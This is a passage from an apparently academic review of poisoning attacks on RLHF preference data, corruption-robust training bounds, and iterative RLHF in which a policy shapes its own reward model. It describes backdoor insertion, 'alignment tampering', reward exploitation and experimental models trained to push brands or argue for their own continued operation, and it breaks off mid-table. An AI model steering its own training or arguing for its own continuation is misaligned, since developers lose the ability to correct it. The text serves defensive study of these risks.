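The reward-model stage blocks some poisoned behaviours but lets others through. A preference for length passed through easily because any policy writes both longer and shorter answers, which gave PPO enough variation to reinforce. Compliance with every kind of harmful request is rare in a model already trained to be safe, and PPO can't reinforce responses the policy doesn't write. The best-of-N results fit this explanation, since fine-tuning had taught the model to write the attacker's responses before the reward model selected among them. The explanation is an inference from separate studies, and none of these experiments tested it by varying only how often the policy initially showed the behaviour.

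Attacks with narrow goals also need less poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr needed fewer poisoned comparisons for a backdoor limited to one harmful topic than for one covering all of them. Promoting a brand or an insecure coding habit is a narrower goal still, so results about universal backdoors give little reassurance that advertising would be hard to insert.

Researchers disagree about whether the share or the absolute number of malicious examples matters more. Hillel and colleagues varied both. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial statement 73 per cent of the time. They conclude that the number matters most, and cite a similar result by Souly and colleagues (2025). Rando and Tramèr give more weight to the share, because two passes of PPO at 3 per cent had less effect than one pass at 5 per cent. However, their second pass only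 repeated the same prompts, about 1,300 of them, and they never varied the size of the dataset.

Both could be right, because the outcome depends on how many honest labels bear on the targeted question, as in the counting example of the previous section. Thousands of recipe ratings would do little to counteract a false claim about the stock market, but many honest ratings of answers on that topic would.

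All these experiments used models that are small by the standards of 2026. The largest had 32 billion parameters, and those trained with PPO had at most 13 billion. Larger models were sometimes more vulnerable and sometimes less, so the results don't support a confident prediction about whether the largest commercial systems would be more or less vulnerable.

### Evidence from deployed models

None of these studies reports a confirmed attack on the preference data of a deployed model. This is weak evidence that no attack has happened, because a developer would have to notice an attack and then announce it. In most of the experiments, poisoning barely changed the results of the usual accuracy checks, so a developer could miss it.

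Developers acknowledge that they learn from users. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, in its model GPT-4o as an example of a provider updating its models with feedback. Entezami and Naseh cite pages on which OpenAI and Anthropic explain how they use customers' data. These statements show that ratings can reach training, but estimating the risk also requires knowing how many ratings one person can contribute on a subject, how the developer filters them, and how much weight they get relative to paid labels. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders cannot evaluate.

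## What can be guaranteed when some feedback is corrupted

Poisoning experiments test particular attacks, so a defence that survives them may fail against others. A theorem can cover every attack within a stated limit. The usual limit is ε-contamination, in which an attacker inspects N preference pairs and changes up to εN of them in any way, including rewriting the responses. With ε = 0.01 and 160,000 pairs, the attacker can change up to 1,600. The developer knows ε, or an upper limit on it, but not which pairs were changed.

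Guarantees of this kind limit the suboptimality gap, V(π*) − V(π), where V is the average true reward, π* is a target policy (usually the best one) and π is the policy that training produces. When π* is the best policy, the gap equals the regret. Because the gap averages over prompts, a small gap doesn't rule out a backdoor that only a rare cue triggers.

### Trimming, confidence sets and pessimism

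In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024, revised July 2026) gave what they believe are the first methods with provable guarantees for learning from a fixed, contaminated set of preferences. They assume a linear MDP, in which d features describe each state-action pair, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. Feature vectors have length at most 1 and the vector of reward weights at each step has length at most √d, so the reward at any step is at most √d.

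Their method begins with trimmed maximum likelihood. Ordinary fitting finds the reward weights θ that make all the labels most probable, while the trimmed version also chooses which pairs to leave out:

maximise over θ, and over sets S of (1−ε)N pairs: Σ_{i ∈ S} log P_θ(label i).

The algorithm fits θ, keeps the pairs whose labels are most probable under that fit, and repeats until the improvement is tiny. If the attacker may also have altered responses, the algorithm first filters out unusual feature vectors.

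Suppose the data contain 1,000 comparisons of responses A and B, and 800 of the honest labels favour A. The table shows the effect of trimming with ε = 0.1.

| Attack | Labels, A to B | Labels after trimming | Estimated chance that people prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 to 200 | 800 to 100 | 89% |
| 100 labels for A reversed | 700 to 300 | 700 to 200 | 78% |
| 100 labels for B reversed | 900 to 100 | 900 to 0 | 100% |

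The true figure is 80 per cent. Trimming works well when the false labels go against the majority, because the estimate would otherwise be 70 per cent. It makes the estimate less accurate when the false labels add to the majority, and it distorts the estimate even when no labels are false.

The next step is a confidence set of plausible rewards. It contains every θ of permitted size whose average log-likelihood per pair is within ζ of the fitted one, where

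ζ = 6εH√d + 2(d/N) · log(HN/δ)

and δ is the accepted probability of failure. More data shrink the second term but not the first, because the number of false pairs grows with the dataset.

The last step applies pessimism by choosing the policy whose smallest advantage over a reference policy, across all rewards in the set, is greatest. The developer compares against a reference policy because preferences determine only differences in reward. Finding the best policy for a given reward also requires a reinforcement learning method that tolerates corrupted data.

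### Three bounds and their coverage assumptions

How much the attacker can achieve depends on how well the honest data cover the features. Mandal and colleagues consider three assumptions.

- Uniform coverage. The compared responses differ in every direction of feature space. The number ξ measures the least-covered direction.

- Low relative condition number. The data need to vary only in directions that matter for the target policy. The number α is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the variation under the target policy to the variation in the data.

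- Bounded generalised coverage ratio. The target policy's average features must lie in well-covered directions, and ν is large when they don't. The resulting bound also assumes a low relative condition number.

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Coverage | Suboptimality gap at most |
|---|---|
| Uniform | (H³ + √(Hd)) · ε^{1−o(1)} / ξ |
| Low relative condition number | H²dκ√(αε) + H^{5/4}d^{3/4}(αε)^{1/4} |
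| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | νκH²d^{3/2}√ε |

The exponent 1−o(1) means the bound is almost proportional to ε when ε is small. The constant κ is the greatest change in reward difference per unit change in choice probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model it is at least 4, and it reaches 22 if reward differences can be as large as 3.

Under uniform coverage, false pairs can shift the estimated reward by only about ε/ξ in any direction. Coverage matters because if only 1 per cent of pairs compare medical answers, an attacker who can change 1 per cent of the data can replace all of them. The theorem excludes this case by requiring ξ to be at least 5ε.

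With weaker coverage, some directions have too little data to determine the reward, so the proof relies on how well each candidate reward fits the labels. Moving the predicted probabilities by t from their best-fitting values lowers the likelihood by only about t². If corruption means the proof must accept rewards whose likelihood is up to ε below the maximum, their predictions can be wrong by about √ε. When ε is 0.0001, that is an error of about 1 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent if the error were ε itself.

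The fourth root comes from the search for the worst plausible reward. The search requires the slope of the best achievable value with respect to the reward, but the method behind this bound returns only the value. Estimating a slope from values with errors of size e leaves an error of about √e, so an error of √ε becomes ε^{1/4}, or 10 per cent in the same example. Mandal and colleagues remove this extra loss with a method that also returns the policy's average features, which give the slope directly.

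### Applying the bounds to a language model

Take responses of 500 tokens and only 10 features, set ν and κ to 1, and ignore the omitted constants. The third bound is then H²d^{3/2}√ε, or about 7.9 million times √ε. If each step earns between 0 and √d, the worst possible gap is H√d, or about 1,581. The bound is informative only if it is smaller than this, which requires

√ε < 1/(Hd), or ε < 4 × 10⁻⁸.

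That is one false pair in 25 million, so a single false pair among 160,000 exceeds the limit. At that contamination level, the theorem also requires about 10²⁴ preference pairs. In ordinary RLHF, only the last token earns reward, so the worst possible gap is √d, and ε would have to be below 1.6 × 10⁻¹³.

Even with uniform coverage, the bound can be too large to be useful, because its exact form contains a factor exp(2L), where L is the greatest length of a whole response's feature vector. L can be as large as √H, so the factor can reach about 3 × 10¹⁹ when H = 500 tokens.

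The confidence set has no hidden constants, so we can calculate how much corruption removes the guarantee. A reward of zero for everything gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, so its average log-likelihood is at most 0.69 below that of any other reward. The set therefore includes the zero reward whenever 6εH√d is at least 0.69, which happens at about 12 false pairs in 160,000. Under a zero reward, no policy is better than the reference policy, so the pessimistic method can't guarantee any improvement.

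Even ten features is unrealistically few for the token-level MDP, where every combination of text and next token leads to a different text. Linear transition probabilities need at least one feature for each combination, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the first token after a single prompt already requires 50,000 features. However, the transitions in that MDP are known exactly, while Mandal and colleagues' method has to allow for learning them from corrupted data. A proof designed for text might therefore depend much less on H. This theorem provides no useful protection for language models, but its bounds don't show that they are easy to corrupt.

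The one-step formulation sets H = 1, which removes the explicit dependence on length. The √ε bound is then informative for ε below 1/d², which is 1 per cent with 10 features and one pair in 16 million with 4,000. Uniform coverage is also harder to satisfy with more features. Feature differences have length at most 2, so with 4,000 features the average squared difference in the least-covered direction is at most 0.001, and the condition on ξ then limits ε to 0.02 per cent. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) notes that practical data often fail to meet a strict feature-coverage assumption.

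When only a few features matter, *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) replaces d in the bound with the number of relevant features, up to a logarithmic factor. The result applies to learning from observed rewards under uniform coverage, and the bound still contains H³.

The one-step model also has drawbacks. The data must cover whole responses, which can make the guarantee depend on response length again. If each token of a 500-token answer is 1 per cent more likely under the trained policy than under the reference policy, the whole answer is 145 times as likely. A one-step guarantee also does not cover conversations, tool use, or recovery from a bad opening that someone else supplies.

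### Robust DPO with a limit on label flips

In their paper on robust DPO, Yang and colleagues assume the attacker can flip at most K labels. For a log-linear policy, flipping a pair's label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. Their defence is to score each pair by the length of that vector and remove the K pairs with the highest scores. Flipping a label doesn't change the score, so the attacker can't affect which pairs are removed. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

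They prove that the parameters stay within Δ/μ of those from ordinary DPO on honest data throughout training, where

Δ = b + K · s_{K+1} / (N − K).

Here b is the largest change in the honest gradient caused by removing the pairs, s_{K+1} is the highest remaining score, and μ measures the curvature of the trimmed loss. The proof assumes that training stays within a bounded region and that the remaining pairs cover all the directions in which the parameters move. The horizon doesn't appear because the features describe whole responses. The developer must also know an upper limit on the number of flips, because the guarantee fails if K is too low, and the method discards more honest data than necessary if K is too high.

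Calculating b requires the honest labels, so Yang and colleagues also give an upper bound on Δ that uses only the scores. That bound is always at least (s₁ + … + s_K)/N, which is the most that K flips can shift the gradient of ordinary DPO. It therefore guarantees that the flips have a limited effect, but it can't show that trimming is better than no defence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rank methods.

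### Learning online and with several agents

An online learner can collect the comparisons it lacks. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that collects one comparison in each of N rounds, always against the same reference trajectory, while an attacker flips at most K labels. A false label does the most damage when the comparison involves features the learner has rarely seen, so their algorithm gives such comparisons less weight, and it sets the weight before the label arrives. The algorithm is also optimistic: it chooses policies that would do well under a favourable but plausible reward, because trying them produces the missing data.

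Their objective is the average reward in the worst share q of outcomes, with q = 1 giving the ordinary average. With known transitions, the total regret over N rounds is at most about

κd√(N/q) + κdK/q.

If a constant share ε of labels is false, the bound on average regret per round approaches κdε/q. With 10 features (d = 10), whole-response rewards between −1 and 1, and 1 per cent of labels flipped (ε = 0.01), the bound is about 0.5 at q = 1, ignoring constants. This is informative because regret per round cannot exceed 2. At q = 0.05 the bound is about 10, which is too large to guarantee anything, because an error confined to rare bad outcomes counts up to 20 times as much.

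H does not appear in this result partly because Ni and Lai scale the features of a whole trajectory to length at most 1. They point out that the simplified bound may not hold if each step has its own scale. The method also requires exploration, so a developer would have to show people responses that might be poor.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the contamination model to n agents, each with its own preferences. Its measure of failure is the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by changing only its own policy. Under uniform coverage, the bound on this gap is almost proportional to ε. If the data cover only an equilibrium and single-agent deviations from it, the part of the bound due to corruption grows as H^{5/2}nd^{3/4}√ε. With H = 500 steps, d = 10 features and all other constants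 set to 1, this second bound is informative only when ε is below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

The multi-agent analysis also separates two kinds of coverage, and a dataset can have plenty of one but little of the other. Learning rewards requires pairs of responses whose features differ, because a feature that is identical in both cancels out of the comparison. Learning transitions requires variety in the features themselves. Finding an exact equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, so Nika and colleagues also give a faster algorithm for a weaker equilibrium, in which no agent gains by deciding to ignore a mediator's recommendations before seeing them.

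### Random noise is an easier problem

A developer who expects careless labelling can assume that each label is wrong independently with probability p. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use this assumption to correct the DPO loss. If ℓ is the loss for the recorded label and ℓ′ is the loss with the label reversed, the corrected loss is

( (1−p)ℓ − pℓ′ ) / (1−2p).

Averaged over the random errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct label. Suppose there are 800 honest labels for A and 200 for B. If each label has a 10 per cent chance of being flipped, the result is about 740 for A and 260 for B. The correction changes the estimated share for A from 74 per cent to (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 80 per cent, which matches the honest labels.

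An attacker can concentrate the errors instead of spreading them evenly. If 300 reversals produce a tie, as in the earlier counting example, the corrected estimate is (0.5 − p)/(1 − 2p), which is 50 per cent for every p below one half. Those reversals are only 0.2 per cent of a dataset of 160,000, so a correct estimate of the overall error rate wouldn't reveal the attack.

Trimming can fail on the same example if each prompt has its own reward parameters. Each label in the tied comparison has probability one half, while honest but unusual labels elsewhere may have a probability of 5 per cent, so the trimmed fit removes the honest labels first. This doesn't contradict the contamination theorems, because the damaged prompt contributes little to the average gap. A security guarantee would need a separate limit on the gap for each sensitive topic, and enough honest data on that topic to support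 it.

### Labellers with their own preferences

A labeller may misreport to steer the model towards their own preferences, without wanting to damage it. For example, someone who prefers cautious medical answers might label every bold answer as terrible to outweigh colleagues who disagree. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if no labeller can get a policy they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. They assume the developer wants to maximise the labellers' average reward.

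One of their examples has two labellers and two responses, and each response has two features. Response *a* has features (½, ½) and response *b* has (¾, 0). One labeller cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. If both labellers report honestly, *a* has a total reward of 1 and *b* has ¾, so the developer chooses *a*. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the reported total for *a* falls to ½ and the developer chooses *b*. The first labeller's reward rises from ½ to ¾, while the true total falls from 1 to ¾.

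Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences can be manipulated in this way. With one of them, a single labeller can, in the worst case, reduce the average reward almost to zero by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

Requiring strict strategyproofness can also reduce the reward. With k labellers, every strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best average reward in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof treats the choice of policy as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. A strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. That voter may disagree with everyone else, and both options may be nearly worthless. With 40 labellers, the worst case is at most 2.5 per cent of the best average reward. This bound doesn't imply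 that a typical group would do so badly.

Their remedy leaves labellers a small incentive to misreport. The developer fits separate reward weights for each labeller and builds a confidence set around each fit. The developer then takes the median of each weight across labellers and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians those sets allow. Exaggerated reports distort medians less than means. If three people report 3, 5 and 9, changing the 9 to 100 leaves the median at 5 but raises the mean from 5.7 to 36.

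This works only if policies can vary the average of each feature independently. The example with *a* and *b* violates this condition because getting more of the first feature means losing the second. Thoroughness and brevity conflict similarly in text, so the condition is restrictive.

When it holds, a labeller with n comparisons can gain at most about c√(d/n) by misreporting, where c depends on how well those comparisons cover every possible policy. Covering the best policy isn't enough, because a false report could lead to a different one. The suboptimality gap is at most about

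√(d/k) + c*k√(d/n),

where c* measures coverage of the best policy. With 10 features, 40 labellers and c* = 1, the first term is 0.5. Reducing the second term to 0.5 takes 64,000 comparisons from each labeller, or 2.56 million in total, again ignoring constants. The guarantee also considers one labeller acting alone, so it doesn't cover a group that coordinates its reports.

### Few tests on language models

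None of these studies uses a full language model to test a defence with a guarantee against deliberate corruption. Mandal and colleagues provide preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave language-model fine-tuning to future work. Ni and Lai found that their weighting reduced regret under four attacks, whether or not the transitions were known. However, measuring regret requires knowing the true reward, which human preference data don't supply. Kleine Buening and colleagues' contribution is theoretical.

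Yang and colleagues come closest, with 160,000 real preference pairs from Reddit. Their policy assigns probabilities to candidate responses rather than writing text, using 384 fixed features from a sentence-embedding model. They flipped 30 per cent of the labels and measured the KL divergence from a policy trained on honest data. When the flips hit the highest-scoring pairs, trimming cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. That is the easiest case for the defence, because trimming with the correct K removes every false label. Against a targeted attack, trimming combined with a penalty on parameter changes gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. At smaller attack budgets, the defence could do more damage than the attack.

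Defences against random noise have more direct evidence, but one of them barely reduced the damage from deliberate poisoning in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Chowdhury and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B trained with their corrected loss won significantly more comparisons, as judged by GPT-4, than when trained with ordinary DPO or a common label-smoothing method. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) examines poor-quality responses instead of false labels. Supervised fine-tuning on such responses noticeably reduced the reward GPT-2-large earned with DPO, although the difference disappeared once the policy had moved far from its starting point.

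## When the model shapes the data that trains it

The last three sections assumed that a developer collects the preference data before training and that an outsider might corrupt it. In iterative RLHF, the developer keeps collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model on them. If the policy turns every answer into a bulleted list, labellers have no ordinary prose to choose, so the reward model learns little about prose. The policy therefore influences its own future reward, even if every label is honest and nobody is attacking the system.

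The decision processes used so far leave out the policy's effect on the reward model, because their reward function stays the same whatever the policy does. A second, slower decision process could represent this effect. Its state would be the reward model's parameters, its action would be the policy for the next round, and its transition would be the retraining. Ordinary iterative RLHF optimizes the policy in each round without considering the effect on later rounds.

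### A game with a leader and a follower

Economists use the name Stackelberg game for a situation in which one player moves first and another responds after seeing the move. A firm that commits to its output before its rival does can choose with the rival's reaction in mind. In iterative RLHF, the leader is the procedure that sets the policy's parameters θ, and the follower is the procedure that fits the reward model's parameters φ:

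maximise over θ: F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)), where φ*(θ) minimises L(θ, φ).

J is the usual KL-penalised objective, computed with the learned reward r̂. L is the reward model's average loss on responses from the policy, plus a regularisation term. The best-fitting parameters φ* depend on θ because the policy supplies the responses. "Leader" and "follower" describe only the order of optimisation.

The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) traces this arrangement to STA-RLHF, a method that Makar-Limanov and colleagues published in 2024. Making the policy the leader suits a developer who trains the reward model close to convergence between policy updates. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a different game between two policies, in which the follower receives the leader's response before writing its own.

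### Splitting the gradient in two

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out how the leader's objective changes with θ. At the reward model's best fit, the gradient of its loss is zero:

∇_φ L(θ, φ*(θ)) = 0.

This stays true as θ changes, so the derivative of the left side with respect to θ is also zero. Writing H for the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to φ, this gives

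H · dφ*/dθ + ∇²_φθ L = 0, so dφ*/dθ = −H⁻¹ · ∇²_φθ L.

The chain rule then splits the gradient of F into two parts:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ).

The term ∂J/∂θ is the ordinary policy gradient, which holds the reward model fixed. The rest is the parameter-steering term, which measures how the policy's responses affect its score by changing the reward model.

Gauthier and colleagues show that following the full gradient is the same as running an ordinary policy update with a different reward:

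effective reward = r̂(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y), where I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇_φ ℓ(x, y).

Here ℓ is the reward model's loss on one response. The influence function I gives the shift in the reward model's parameters when that response gets slightly more weight in the training data. The vector ḡ is the gradient of the score, averaged over everything the policy writes. The product of I and ḡ is how much training the reward model on this response would raise the policy's average score.

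### Foresight can correct errors or exploit them

Gauthier and colleagues call a policy that maximises the effective reward "naturally self-correcting" because it avoids responses that the reward model overrates. They also write that a response earns a bonus if generating it pushes the reward model towards overestimating it. These descriptions seem to conflict, but the formula shows when each applies.

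Suppose people give each response a mark equal to its true reward r, and the reward model minimises half the squared error. The steering term is then

−( r̂(x, y) − r(x, y) ) · ḡᵀH⁻¹∇_φ r̂(x, y).

The first factor is the error in the score. The second is a spillover, which is positive if raising this response's score also raises the policy's average score. When the spillover is positive, overrated responses lose effective reward and underrated ones gain it, as the self-correcting account requires. If it is negative, overrated responses gain effective reward instead.

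Suppose a reward model's only input is whether an answer is polite (f = 1) or rude (f = −1), and its score is w · f. The policy can write a useful polite answer with a true reward of 1, or a terrible rude one with a true reward of −10. If the policy always writes the polite answer, the reward model learns w = 1. If it writes the rude answer with probability q, least squares gives w = 1 + 9q, because the low rewards for rude answers make politeness look more valuable.

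At q = 0, the ordinary gradient with respect to q is −2, since an answer scoring −1 replaces one scoring 1. The steering term is +9, so the full gradient is 7 and favours some rude answers. The table compares always writing the polite answer with the policy that maximises F, leaving out the KL penalty.

| | Always polite | Best policy with foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rude answers | 0% | 19% |
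| Score of a polite answer | 1 | 2.75 |
| Average score | 1 | 1.68 |
| Average true reward | 1 | −1.14 |

Every mark in this example is honest, and ordinary training would have kept the polite answer. Foresight made the outcome worse because the leader maximizes its score after retraining rather than the true reward. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that raising this score does not necessarily raise true utility. They argue informally that foresight should still help by keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate, but this example is an exception.

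The exploitation depends on the reward model being too simple to score the two answers separately. Otherwise it would learn scores of 1 and −10, and writing rude answers would gain nothing. If a reward model fits the true reward exactly, the steering term has no errors to multiply. Honest labels matter too, because r in the formula is the reward implied by the labels. If people consistently overrate some kind of answer, foresight favours that answer even when the spillover is positive.

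### Alignment collapse

PPO and similar methods leave out the steering term. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure to reach the game's equilibrium "alignment collapse". In their account, the policy exploits responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses reinforces the errors.

The second step is puzzling, since honest labels on an overrated response should lower its score. The paper's appendix gives a more convincing version, in which the reward model corrects each error, but by then the policy has shifted to other overrated responses. The failure lasts only if the reward model cannot represent the true reward or keeps forgetting what it has learned.

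Their simplest experiment uses a reward model of the first kind. Each "response" is a list of 50 numbers, and the true reward has a single peak that depends on only three of them. The reward model is linear, so it has no peak, and moving further in some direction always raises its score. Over 300 rounds, ordinary training relied increasingly on the 47 irrelevant numbers, and the true reward fell.

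Gauthier and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of this process settles at a suboptimal point. In a one-dimensional example, the true reward is 10 · exp(−0.3(y − 2)²), which peaks at y = 2, and the policy incurs a penalty of y²/2. With no weight decay, training settles at about y = 2.84, where the true and learned rewards are both 8.1. The reward model therefore scores the policy's current responses correctly, and its only error is about which changes would improve them. A developer who checked its scores against fresh marks for those responses would find nothing wrong, and would need marks for different responses to find the error.

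In a second experiment, each response had 10 numbers, and the reward model was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. It trained on the 50 most recent samples, with five new ones added each round. Over 4,000 rounds, ordinary training moved towards the peak and then drifted away.

The collapse almost disappeared when the reward model had 256 units in each layer. When the small network kept every past sample, ordinary training approached the peak, but keeping the latest 500 samples instead of 50 did not reliably help. These results show that collapse depends on the reward model's capacity and memory, contrary to Gauthier and colleagues' conclusion that leaving out the steering term inevitably drives training towards it. A developer might do better to keep old comparisons and use a larger reward model than to change how the policy trains.

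### The proposed correction and its sign

Their own remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the steering term to the reward with a weight γ. Calculating H⁻¹ is impractical for a large model, so they replace H with the identity matrix. They also replace ḡ, the average gradient over all the policy's responses, with the gradient for the response in question. For squared error, the correction becomes

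−γ · ( r̂(x, y) − r(x, y) ) · ‖∇_φ r̂(x, y)‖².

A squared length is never negative, so this correction always has the opposite sign to the error, penalising overrated responses and favouring underrated ones. In the example of the polite and rude answers, the exact steering term gives the rude answer a bonus of 9, while the simplified term gives it a penalty of 9γ. The simplification therefore removes the incentive to exploit spillovers, as well as saving computation.

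It also requires the true reward. Writing a for γ‖∇_φ r̂‖², the corrected reward is

(1 − a) · r̂(x, y) + a · r(x, y),

a weighted combination of the learned reward and the true one. At the peak in the linear experiment, a is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, so the policy trains on 1.2 times the true reward minus 0.2 times the learned one. It is no surprise that the corrected policy ended close to the peak, in this experiment and in the one with a neural network. Those experiments show that the correction works when the developer already knows the answer.

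Gauthier and colleagues recognise that the true reward is unavailable in practice and offer substitutes. The May 2026 version drops the error and penalises ‖∇_φ r̂‖² everywhere, which discourages underrated responses as well as overrated ones. A later revision restores the error's sign by estimating the error from the reward model's latest update. If retraining has just reduced the margin by which a response beats its rival, the reward model had probably been overrating that response. In their language-model run, this estimate had the right sign about 93 per cent of the time.

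### The experiment with Llama

The policy in that run was Llama-3.2-1B. In each of 500 rounds, it wrote eight responses to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. A frozen copy of the same Llama model stood in for human judgement. In the reward model, only the final layer was trained. Other language models judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table compares each correction with ordinary iterative RLHF.

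| Correction | Version and judge | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the simulated true preferences | May 2026, Llama-3.3-70B | 188 | 144 | 485 |
| No estimate of the error | May 2026, Llama-3.3-70B | 140 | 135 | 542 |
| Uses the simulated true preferences | Revision, Qwen3.5-9B | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Error estimated from the latest update | Revision, Qwen3.5-9B | 242 | 201 | 374 |

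The correction that uses true preferences clearly helped, but it had more information because it used the simulated judge's preferences for all eight responses, while ordinary training used them only for the response it selected. The simulated judge was also unusual in rating responses by how predictable their text was to the frozen model, the model the policy started from, so the correction may have worked partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, as a KL penalty would.

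The corrections that a developer could use in practice had much weaker results. The version with no estimate of the error won and lost almost equally often. The version with an estimate did better, but its advantage on the 758 ordinary factual questions had a one-sided p-value of 0.037, or 0.074 in a two-sided test. Each method used a single random seed, so these tests don't cover variation between training runs. Gauthier and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

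### Does the strong-convexity premise hold?

The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. This guarantees a single best fit and makes H invertible. Gauthier and colleagues tested the assumption on their small neural network by calculating H at 81 points during training. If the loss were strongly convex, H would have only positive eigenvalues, but its smallest eigenvalue was negative at every point and reached −10.2. The assumption therefore failed, and the reward model was not at a minimum of its loss at any of the 81 points.

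They then checked whether replacing H with the identity matrix changes the steering direction. The two calculations gave similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This supports the simplification in this small network, but not the theory behind it, because both calculations assume that the reward model is at its best fit. The check also did not change ḡ, and replacing ḡ reversed the sign for the rude answer. A more direct test would be to retrain the reward model with and without certain responses, then compare the change in scores with the prediction.

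The Llama experiment comes closer to satisfying the premise. It trained only a linear layer of the reward model, so the Bradley-Terry loss is convex, and adding a quadratic penalty would make it strongly convex. Training the whole reward model doesn't guarantee convexity.

### When good answers carry a bias

Alignment collapse depends on the reward model mispredicting the labels it would receive. A policy can also shape its reward when the labels are honest and the reward model predicts them well. This happens if the policy's good answers share an unwanted feature that its bad answers lack, because training rewards whatever the preferred responses have in common.

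In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) use the title term for cases in which a model undergoing RLHF influences its preference data so that training reinforces an undesired behaviour. To demonstrate this, they deliberately fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to link response quality with a bias towards the word "AI". Half of the training responses to prompts containing "can you" were accurate and safe but used the word constantly. The other half avoided it but were unhelpful and told users to do harmful things. The experiment shows what can happen if a model has such a link, but gives no evidence of how often ordinary training produces one, which Hahm and colleagues call an open question.

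For each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked four of this model's responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked responses formed a preference pair. The word appeared only in the preferred response in 41.2 per cent of pairs and only in the rejected response in 0.12 per cent. However, when two responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79.4 per cent of the time.

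The bias rate is the share of responses to 500 test prompts that contain the word. It rose from 0.194 to 1.00 under both PPO and DPO. Under best-of-16 sampling, which can only select from what the policy already writes, it rose from 0.20 to 0.60. Only about a fifth of the prompts in the source dataset contain "can you", so a rate of 1.00 means PPO and DPO spread the bias well beyond the prompts that originally triggered it.

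The same thing happened with other biases. Hahm and colleagues trained models whose good answers contained a bias, such as promoting a brand, making sexist claims or arguing for the model's own continued operation. Best-of-N sampling amplified all nine biases they tested.

### Human labels and controls

To check that the preference didn't come from using GPT-4.1 as the judge, Hahm and colleagues asked 20 people to choose the best and worst of four responses to 50 prompts each. In 36.1 per cent of the 993 usable cases, the best response was biased and the worst wasn't, while the reverse was true in 1.3 per cent. People and GPT-4.1 therefore favoured the biased responses to a similar degree. That is expected when the alternative is often harmful advice, so the survey confirms the labels but doesn't make the link more realistic.

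A control experiment varied how closely bias was linked to response quality. When biased and unbiased responses were of similar quality, best-of-N sampling did not raise the bias rate. When biased responses were only slightly better, the rate still rose from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent, and pairs in which only the preferred response was biased outnumbered pairs in which only the rejected response was biased by 34 to 1. A preference label records which response is better but not by how much, so a small but consistent advantage can produce labels nearly as one-sided as a large one.

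The trigger phrase was unnecessary. Hahm and colleagues trained another model that showed the link on all prompts. The table gives its bias rate under best-of-N sampling and the rate expected if the reward model always scored a biased response highest when one was available. The expected rate, 1 − (1 − 0.454)^N, assumes that every prompt has the same initial bias rate.

| Responses sampled (N) | Observed bias rate | If always chosen when available |
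|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | almost 100% |

The observed rates are close to this ceiling. Amplification this strong requires only that the reward model score good answers higher, not that it favor the word itself. Hahm and colleagues confirmed this with four publicly available reward models. When two responses were otherwise similar, all four usually gave the higher score to the one without the word. Best-of-N sampling with these models still raised the bias rate, because the tampering model's good answers were the biased ones.

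Reward models trained on the tampering model's data acquired a bias of their own. The standard reward model preferred the response with the word in 76.9 per cent of otherwise similar pairs. To isolate the effect of this bias, Hahm and colleagues used the tainted data to train reward models for two policies that lacked the link. Under PPO, the bias rate rose from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. These increases are much smaller than the rise to 100 per cent in the main experiment, which suggests that the policy's own link caused most of the amplification, although the comparison is rough because the models differ.

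### Attempts to detect and prevent it

Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to ignore misleading features. InfoRM is trained to discard information that doesn't help predict the label. RRM adds training pairs that use responses to other prompts, and WARM averages the weights of several reward models. The table shows the results with PPO. The win rate is against the initial tampering model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

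| Reward model | Highest bias rate | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|
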